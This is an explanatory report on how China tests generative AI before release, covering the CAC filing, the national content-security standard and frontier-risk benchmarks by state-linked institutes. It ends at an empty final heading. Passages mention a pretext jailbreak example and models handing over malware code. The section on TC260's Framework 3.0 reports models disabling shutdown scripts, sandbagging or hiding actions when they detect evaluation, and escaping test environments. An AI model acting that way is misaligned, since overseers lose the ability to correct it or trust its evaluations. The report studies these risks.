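# How China tests AI models before release, and how this differs from Western evaluation

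## What China requires before a generative AI service opens to the public

Since August 2023, a company that wants to open a chatbot or an image generator to the public in mainland China has had to assess the service's security and complete a filing (备案, *bei'an*) with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC can also test the model before launch. Such a test is an evaluation, in which testers give a model questions or tasks and score its answers to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Developers can evaluate their own models, but they have an interest in the result. A body outside the developer that tests a model is called a third-party evaluator, and it can be a government institute, a non-profit or another company.

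Testers can check a model for content security or for frontier risks, which are quite different. Content security means keeping a model's output free of material that Chinese rules forbid, especially politically sensitive material. Frontier risks are severe harms from highly capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, deception, and loss of human control. A model that avoids forbidden political content may still explain how to make a pathogen. The two concerns are easy to confuse in Chinese because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review from a Beijing-based social enterprise, notes that when the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, the official English version used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had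 used "security". An English headline about a Chinese "AI safety assessment" may therefore refer to little more than a check for banned content.

### Which services the rule covers

Article 17 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires some providers to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the Library of Congress (2023) translation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The April 2023 draft was broader and would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering generative AI to the public.

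The phrase about public opinion comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), which the regulator wrote with the Ministry of Public Security for forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming. The definition also covers any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or that can mobilize them to act. Pi, Li and Singh found that regulators apply the rule to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users, even though a chatbot that talks to one user at a time does not obviously fit the definition. Their paper, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), compares the Chinese system with the UK's register of public-sector algorithms.

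Article 2 of the rule exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), written by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interprets this as a concession to comments on the draft that lightened the burden on research and reassured companies that wanted a model only for their own staff. A laboratory may therefore train a very capable model and run it internally indefinitely without filing anything, because the duty to file depends on whether the model is offered to the public, regardless of its capabilities.

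It is not always clear whether the rule covers sales to other businesses. Article 22 counts anyone who supplies generative AI through a programming interface (API) as a provider, so supplying it this way does not exempt a company if the public ultimately uses the service. The uncertainty arises when only a client's employees use the product. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and reported anecdotes of regulators applying the rule to some enterprise-only products. Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, argued that the word "provider" contributes to the uncertainty because it covers both the maker of a model and the company that builds an app on top of it. For instance, the app builder must guard against discrimination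 in the choice of training data, even though it has never seen that data.

Article 2 does not cover a service that a company runs only for users abroad, and Bit Wise thought some firms might launch overseas first while they waited for a decision in China. If a foreign service reaches users in China and breaks the rules, the CAC notifies other agencies under Article 20, and they then take "technical measures", presumably blocking. Pi inferred that a foreign company could in principle comply and operate, but knew of none that did.

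The Measures do not mention the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run once they are posted. On a plain reading, posting weights is not a service that generates content for the public, so Article 17 does not cover it. Anyone who then uses those weights to build a public chatbot in mainland China does have to file. This is an inference from the wording, and Article 7 complicates it a little, because it requires providers to use foundation models "that have lawful sources" and Pi found it unclear whether a foreign open model such as Meta's LLaMA qualifies. If this reading is right, there is a large gap in the system of testing before release, because a developer can release its model's weights worldwide without the test it would need to offer a public chatbot in Shanghai.

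### Three procedures with similar names

English sources tend to call everything "registration", and this causes a good deal of confusion, because China runs three procedures side by side.

The oldest requirement is the algorithm filing. It began in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and ranks what users see, and Sheehan and Du (2022) described it as one of the earliest experiments in building tools to govern AI. A provider fills in an online form about its algorithm and attaches a self-assessment, no later than ten working days after the service starts. In January 2023, further rules extended the requirement to "deep synthesis", roughly AI-made or AI-altered media. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the filing is fairly easy and largely a formality.

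The generative AI filing is the most demanding of the three, and the only one that normally involves officials testing a model. Article 17 doesn't mention it and refers only to the algorithm filing. Regulators created it alongside that older procedure after the Measures came out, but didn't give it its own name in the rules. Lawyers speak of a "large model filing" and of a "dual" system. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

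Registration (登记) applies to an application that calls a model that has already completed the generative AI filing, such as a shop's customer assistant running on a large company's chatbot. Local cyberspace offices handle registration, and the applicant does not have to submit a security assessment report.

### How a filing proceeds

*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), gives the most concrete official description of the process. A company first contacts the cyberspace office of its province and receives a form. It then evaluates its own model and assembles the form, the security assessment report, the user agreement and privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides access to the model, including one test account with added moderation switched on and another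 with it off, so that officials can see what the model produces without the extra filter.

The provincial office reads the papers and runs technical tests. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once the province approves, the national CAC reviews the papers again and does its own technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to its public list. If the company fails at the national stage, it has to start the filing again. The guide sets no deadline for either office and no limit on the number of rounds. According to Bit Wise, these rounds can include repeated fine-tuning (further training to change the model's behaviour). Companies seem to stay in contact with the regulator after launch, much as ordinary online platforms do.

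The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed disagreed about how the process works. Some said that a company starts it, others that it always begins with a request from the CAC after the algorithm filing. Some had seen provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward filings to the national CAC. Several believed that the CAC had contracted the testing out to third-party agencies, but the interviews did not reveal which ones. In Guangdong province, the company takes the first step and the province runs the tests, according to Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau (广州市工业和信息化局). Practice may differ elsewhere, and it may have changed since August 2024, when the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing and lower its cost to companies.

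### What the official counts include

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals of filings and registrations. The 2023 figure in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) comes from a CAC report. The year-end figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CAC statements in MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest totals are in the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*.

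| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New registrations have begun to outnumber new filings. In September and October 2026, the authorities added 224 registered applications and 133 filed services. According to a University of Cologne blog, the new filings included three services that run on mobile phones and one "anthropomorphic" service, a category of human-like companions for which the CAC and four other agencies had issued separate rules in April.

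The much larger figure of "6,000+ filings", which readers may also see, almost certainly refers to the algorithm filing. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* explains that companies file each algorithm separately, so one firm can appear many times. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, including 33 from Tencent, and about 87 per cent of the entries were for generative AI. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* reported that the registry was growing by 250 to 300 generative tools a month earlier that year. At that pace, it would have passed 6,000 entries around the turn of 2026. Most of those entries went through the easy online procedure, so citing them all as models that the Chinese state has tested would overstate the number several times over.

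App stores do some of the enforcement. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), by two other Han Kun lawyers, reports that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT features on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, and told developers that they lacked the necessary licences. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that Apple opened a compliance page in November 2026 for developers whose apps in mainland China offer chatbots, image or video generation, or voice and face editing. Developers must supply the information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. A small developer may therefore first encounter the rule in Apple's form, well before any official looks at the app.

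### A register or a licence

Researchers disagree about whether these requirements amount to a licence. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) reported that, according to lawyers, many firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. This is consistent with her broader argument that Chinese AI rules enable the industry more than they restrain it. Matt Sheehan (2024) took nearly the opposite view in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, writing that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

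On the text alone, Zhang's argument is stronger. Article 17 refers to an algorithm filing that is due after launch. The 2018 provisions require an assessment report before launch, and officials can review it in writing and order a new assessment, but the company does not have to wait for approval. Article 23 of the Measures treats administrative permits separately, as something other laws may require. Pi and colleagues also cite a Shenzhen subsidy of up to RMB 1 million for each registered algorithm.

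Accounts of the process in practice suggest otherwise. In the Guangzhou procedure, two offices must both approve the service, which receives a number only at the end. Concordia AI judged that the process "resembles a licensing regime", and Pi and colleagues classed it as pre-market approval. Sheehan's description seems right for a public chatbot built on a company's own model. Zhang's fits the algorithm filing and the registration of applications fairly well, and some of the lawyers behind the two accounts may have had different procedures in mind.

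The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count refusals. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from companies that never applied. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing. This figure is not a pass rate, because 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted a public launch.

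Pi and colleagues point out that the meetings with local officials and the repeated testing, which make the filing work like a licence, have no explicit legal basis. None of the 24 articles of the Measures describes a refusal or sets a deadline for the regulator to answer. Officials can therefore delay a launch without issuing a decision, which presumably leaves the company with little to appeal against. Because the process is informal, the CAC can also tighten or relax the tests without amending any regulation, and outsiders have difficulty assessing the quality of the scrutiny. Working from public documents, Pi and colleagues could not establish how officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have the capacity to do so.

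## What the filing tests measure, and who runs them

China has published the tests that a company should run on its own model, but not the ones that officials run. The company's tests are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, usually cited as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, oversaw the drafting. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax took part, so AI companies helped write the tests for their own products. The standard is "recommended" and has no legal force of its own, but its introduction gives filing and testing as purposes. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft, Bit Wise said the standard might become binding in practice.

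### Thirty-one risks in five categories

The standard lists 31 risks, and an answer counts as safe if it contains none of them. The last two columns of the table give the minimum numbers of blocked keywords and general test questions a developer must prepare for each risk.

| Category | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
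| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | – | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | – | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless medical or financial answers | – | 20 |

Developers almost everywhere try to limit some of these, such as pornography and breaches of privacy. Others, such as content that harms "the national image", are targets of Chinese political censorship.

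The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 terms, and the developer must update it at least once a week. Software uses it to filter training data and check what users type. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 terms, so the developer chooses the other 7,500. Developers also need classification models, which use machine learning to sort material by type of risk and can catch a forbidden idea expressed without any forbidden word. These models must cover all 31 risks.

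### Question banks and pass marks

A developer prepares three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. The general bank has at least 2,000 questions across all 31 risks. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all on the first two categories. The third has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. Without this third bank, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything that sounded political.

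| What the developer checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| General questions, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% safe |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions not to refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |

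The developer also samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and must reject any source with more than 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" material.

Nearly all these numbers come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. The final standard changed some details. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports, and training data must be sampled separately for text, images, audio and video. The 90 per cent mark, which the May 2024 draft had put in an appendix "for reference", is now in the main text. But the final standard requires only one software check of 1,000 answers, instead of separate checks by keyword and by classification model.

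### What a passing model can still get wrong

If a developer uses the smallest samples allowed, people read the model's answers to 1,000 general questions, and at least 900 must be safe. The model may answer at most 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuse at most 15 of the 300 it should answer.

A test like this is good at catching common failures. A model that answers 15 per cent of the questions in the bank unsafely would give about 150 unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000. The limit is 100, and the model's chance of staying within it is less than one in 10,000.

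The test is much worse at catching rare, severe failures. If a model gives usable instructions for a poison once in every 10,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 will miss this about nine times in ten. A tester who did find it would count it as one unsafe answer among the 100 allowed, the same as an insulting remark about someone's age. A service that answered a million such questions a day would give out the instructions about 100 times a day.

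The average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 20 about harm to another person's health, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A model that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point. To catch this, a test would need a separate pass mark for each grave risk, perhaps failing the model on a single confirmed case. It would also need testers who kept trying to make the model fail.

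The 90 per cent mark is a little less lenient than it looks, because it applies to the model's output before the service's filters remove anything. The filters should stop some unsafe answers from reaching users, but they don't come with the model's weights, so anyone who downloads an open model and runs it privately may get the unfiltered output.

### The developer, the hired firm and the regulator

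The developer does most of the documented testing. It writes the questions, sets the rules for deciding whether an answer is unsafe, and marks the answers. The standard does not require it to keep the test questions out of the training data, so a developer can train a model on them and get a high score even if the model handles new questions no better than before. TC260-003 required at least three responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, to sign a self-assessment report, but the 2025 standard has no such clause.

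Companies seem to prepare far more than the minimum. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells content-compliance services, said that provincial CAC offices often demanded higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent instead of 95. NetEase earns money from cautious clients, but the Wall Street Journal reported even larger numbers in July 2024, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. People familiar with the matter said that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. Roughly half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The final standard kept the old minimums, but they are probably a poor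 guide to what companies submit.

Developers can also pay an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise in 2024 that almost none did. There is, however, an active market in filing agents, who help with the paperwork but do not test the model independently. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a reporter posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models and contacted sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the CAC to take about four months to review them, and offered a full refund if it rejected them. Improving the model was left to the client.

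More specialised firms do test models. RealAI sells adversarial testing, content filtering and monitoring after launch, and publishes research on AI safety. BotSmart (博特智能) combines filing help with tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to judge other models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, the developer Zhipu AI has said publicly that it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment, and SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI. The filing gives such firms a steady source of customers, whereas their Western counterparts mostly depend on voluntary demand. RealAI and NetEase also helped to draft the standard, which brings them business.

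The regulator's own tests are the least documented. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that the CAC was making companies including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review. Excerpts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* describe officials asking a model batches of questions, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company said that a special CAC team came to its office and worked in the conference room. The company failed the first time, for a reason that "wasn't very clear", so it asked other firms for advice and adjusted its model. It passed the second time, and the whole process took months. According to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a summary of the same report, local CAC offices run the tests and also review training data.

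No official document describes what these tests contain. Outsiders do not know the questions, the pass marks, whether officials follow the standard's sampling method, or which contractors, if any, run the tests. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected content security to come first. The secrecy helps by preventing developers from training their models on the questions. But a company that fails without an explanation has to guess what to fix, and it may make its model refuse far more than the rules require.

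### Criticisms of the tests

Bit Wise pointed out that the 2024 draft did not require red teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. In its hypothetical example, a model refuses a direct question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but gives the facts to a user who claims to be studying foreign misinformation. Bit Wise added that Chinese commercial chatbots resist tricks this simple, partly because services usually close a chat after a refusal.

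The final standard goes somewhat further by suggesting that developers keep a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", use them to improve the model and then test it again. The earlier draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024), had no such bank. The final standard also requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. But the question bank is only an example of a suitable measure and has no minimum size or pass mark, so a developer can still comply with very little adversarial testing.

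*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, found that several Chinese models were easier to trick into giving dangerous information in English than in Chinese. This suggests that safeguards can be uneven across languages, a problem that the new rule on covering every supported language may help reduce. The finding does not show that the CAC approved an unsafe chatbot, because the researchers tested freely available models, which may lack the filters of a filed service.

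Companies can also fake documents. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that a firm could train on forbidden data and hide this from regulators, and several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data were hard to enforce. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, also doubted how closely companies would follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. The CAC's own tests partly address this criticism, because even a company that invents its pass rates has to give officials a working model to test. But officials can't tell from the model's answers whether the company had a licence for its training data.

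The criticism that political content dominates is largely right, although the list of risks alone does not prove it. If a developer writes only the minimum number of questions for each risk, 400 cover "socialist core values" and 450 cover discrimination. The emphasis is clearer in the keyword library and the refusal bank, which do not cover the other three categories, and in reports of what regulators ask for. The 5 per cent limit on refusals applies only to the bank of questions that a model should answer, although the Financial Times wrote that it applies to all questions. The developer writes that bank, which may help to explain how some companies could, as Language Log noted, make their chatbots refuse every question about Xi.

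After launch, the standard requires enough staff to monitor the service, given its size, and a new assessment after each "important" update, a term it does not define. There is little evidence on enforcement. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reported that the authorities had removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but this mostly shows that they police what people post. Bit Wise described continuing contact between the regulator and companies, which is more relevant, but that account rests on interviews from 2024.

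### What happened to the long-term risks

TC260-003 mentioned frontier risks in a single sentence. It required providers to pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It included no test questions or pass marks for these risks. The draft national standard of May 2024, published less than three months later, left the sentence out, and the final standard did not restore it. Neither text gives a reason for the omission.

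A developer's general question bank could still include a question about weapons, under terrorism or harm to health. The question would show whether the model agrees to answer. Determining whether the answer would help someone build a weapon requires a different test, judged by experts, which the standard doesn't include. The standard also has no test of whether a model can copy itself or evade control.

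TC260 moved these subjects to a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and updated a year later. The framework covers both weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it could preview future standards and possibly regulations. Zhang and colleagues urged regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risks. They saw the current standard's numerical pass marks as a useful precedent, evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set measurable limits.

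AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may force a change sooner. An agent can do damage by making a payment or sending a command to another program without writing a forbidden word, and ChinaTalk argued that keyword lists and fixed question banks are poorly suited to agents. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's group on AI, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting.

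## What state-backed institutes test beyond the filing

The filing barely touches frontier risks, but other Chinese bodies test for them. No rule requires developers to take part in these tests, even to get a filing number. Three bodies account for much of the published work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-supported research institute that also trains its own models. Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise, is not a state body, but it wrote its main risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory.

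| | CAICT | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No, companies register if they wish | No | No |
| Who pays? | Unclear | Apparently the laboratory, with state support | Apparently Concordia |
| Are models named? | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Can a bad result delay a release? | No known power | No known power | No |

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an industry alliance that helps to recruit companies. The first round was broad and included an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. CAICT then published results every quarter, usually without attributing scores to companies. In late 2024 it tested sixteen models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions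 in the material a model reads. Its results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, the invention of false facts. In the hallucination results that ChinAI reproduced, all fifteen models hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time.

In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models for the risks of the code they write. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were GLM models from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Ding had missed these tests when concluding that the benchmark was shrinking, but later found them, and ChinAI reported the ratings in a correction.

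The full results followed in November 2025, and Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised them. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. Some tasks tested for ordinary faults and others for misuse, such as making malware. Non-experts who described an attack in words got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced attack prompts, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

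A model could meet the filing standard's 95 per cent refusal threshold and still write malware for a beginner, because the test questions do not have to cover hacking. The 15 models CAICT tested were all open-source, so it presumably needed no permission, and a high-risk rating came too late to prevent their release.

The November report also explains why CAICT had done so little on loss of control. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated loss of control over human-level AI "medium-low priority", because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. It did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed its importance. CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese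 ones look more at compliance with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT's own work has a similar focus. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found sensitive subjects in 6 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote out before answering, and called this a "new type of content security risk".

On 10 February 2026, CAICT added three categories to its AI Safety Benchmark with version 2.0. Frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Scenario safety covers uses in particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport. The third covers AI agents and the platforms they run on.

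According to AI Safety in China, CAICT had published results only for the agent category by April 2026. The tested agents, which run on a user's own device, rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT had published nothing on deception, loss of control or dangerous misuse, and the tests it had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

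For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results afterwards. Ding highlighted the announcement's tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones and agents that automate security work. Certificates give companies a reason to enter, but those that expect to do badly can stay away, so the results may make the industry look safer than it is.

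### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for the risks that CAICT had left aside. In July 2025, it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia, together with a technical report that applied the framework to Chinese and foreign models. The report covered seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
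- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework sets two thresholds in each area. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk the researchers consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If a model is between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. If it is past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

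No model in the 2025 report crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said they would need a more detailed study of how an attacker might use a model. These results are now old, since they describe models released before the summer of 2025.

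The laboratory's researchers later built PACEbench, a test of hacking ability, with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, because they thought existing tests made hacking too easy or too artificial. In many of those tests, a model attacks a single machine known to be vulnerable. In PACEbench, it may have to find which of several machines are vulnerable, chain several attacks together, or get past real security software. The researchers tested seven frontier models. Some succeeded when there was a single, simple vulnerability, but performance dropped sharply in networks of several machines. No model got past a web application firewall, a common defence that filters traffic to a website. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

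At about the same time, CAICT rated most of the coding models it tested as medium or high risk. The two results are compatible because CAICT measured whether a model would hand over working attack code, while PACEbench measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. A model that fails PACEbench can still help a criminal who knows how to use the code.

The laboratory's methods are close to Western ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the laboratory ran its 2025 tests with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute. The article called the work a significant step forward but judged Chinese evaluation far less developed than American or British evaluation. Chinese institutes also have a mixed record of keeping their tests up to date. When Ding checked in mid-2025, the laboratory had not updated Flames, an earlier benchmark of model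 values that it built with Fudan University, since December 2023.

The framework's instruction to suspend a model that crosses the red line is not binding. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of impressions from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to see a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve the model. Companies may also hesitate to give the laboratory early access voluntarily, because it builds competing models.

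### Concordia's risk index

The Shanghai report covered a single point in time, whereas Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models over time in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform combines a model's capability and safety scores into a Risk Index. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model with poor ones.

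*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's early results. Within a year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyber offence and 17 per cent for chemical risks. This maximum depends only on the riskiest model, so it can rise even while most developers improve. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low index throughout, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes and later declines in some areas.

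AI Safety in China reported on 29 May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, since Chinese companies already do this with forbidden political content. Training a model not to deceive its testers is harder, partly because a model that deceives them successfully appears to have passed.

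Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the Shanghai conference. On 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This increase can't safely be compared directly with the earlier percentages, because a new version can change both how the index works and which models it covers. Even so, an increase of that size is hard to reconcile with the reassuring conclusions of 2025.

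Concordia both analyzes Chinese AI safety and takes part in it. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs its own tests, hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference, and publishes the newsletter that supplies much of what English readers know about CAICT. It has an interest in showing that the field is growing and matters. Still, its reporting includes some criticism, and it noted in the newsletter that CAICT had published no results for the new frontier risks.

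### How far the work has reached official policy

Some of the people who run these tests now help write national standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group devoted to AI safety, a subject that an earlier group had handled alongside others such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the new group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

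TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* shows a clearer change, although both versions describe risks that might arise in the future. In the first version, in 2024, the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that gathered resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

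TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of this danger as already present. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and of others that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. In other cases, a model escaped its test environment and broke into real systems outside while trying to raise its test score. The committee concluded that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations. The same problem would affect the filing, because officials judge a model by its answers. The framework also mentions self-improving AI and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

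TC260 wrote the framework under the guidance of the CAC, the regulator behind the filing, and one of the CAC's technical centres helped to draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies had issued guidelines on AI agents. They asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

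People who deal with Chinese regulators are less sure that priorities have changed. Alvin Wang Graylin, another Asia Society fellow, reported after the conference that contacts close to the regulators still understood "safety" as security and control of information, and paid comparatively little attention to biological or chemical misuse. Developers mostly treated safety as following the rules and hardly considered loss of control a priority. Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote it up with Graylin, disagreed and thought official thinking was beginning to change.

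Both accounts can be right, because they describe different layers of the system. Framework 3.0, which appeared two months after the conference, shows that the body that writes the standards and the regulator that guides it share the concern about frontier risks. But the framework is only guidance, and the filing's tests do not yet reflect it. TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Earlier frameworks also offered little practical help. The Carnegie Endowment found the 2025 version's answer to the misuse of open models "unsatisfying", because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from those models.

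### Who can delay a release

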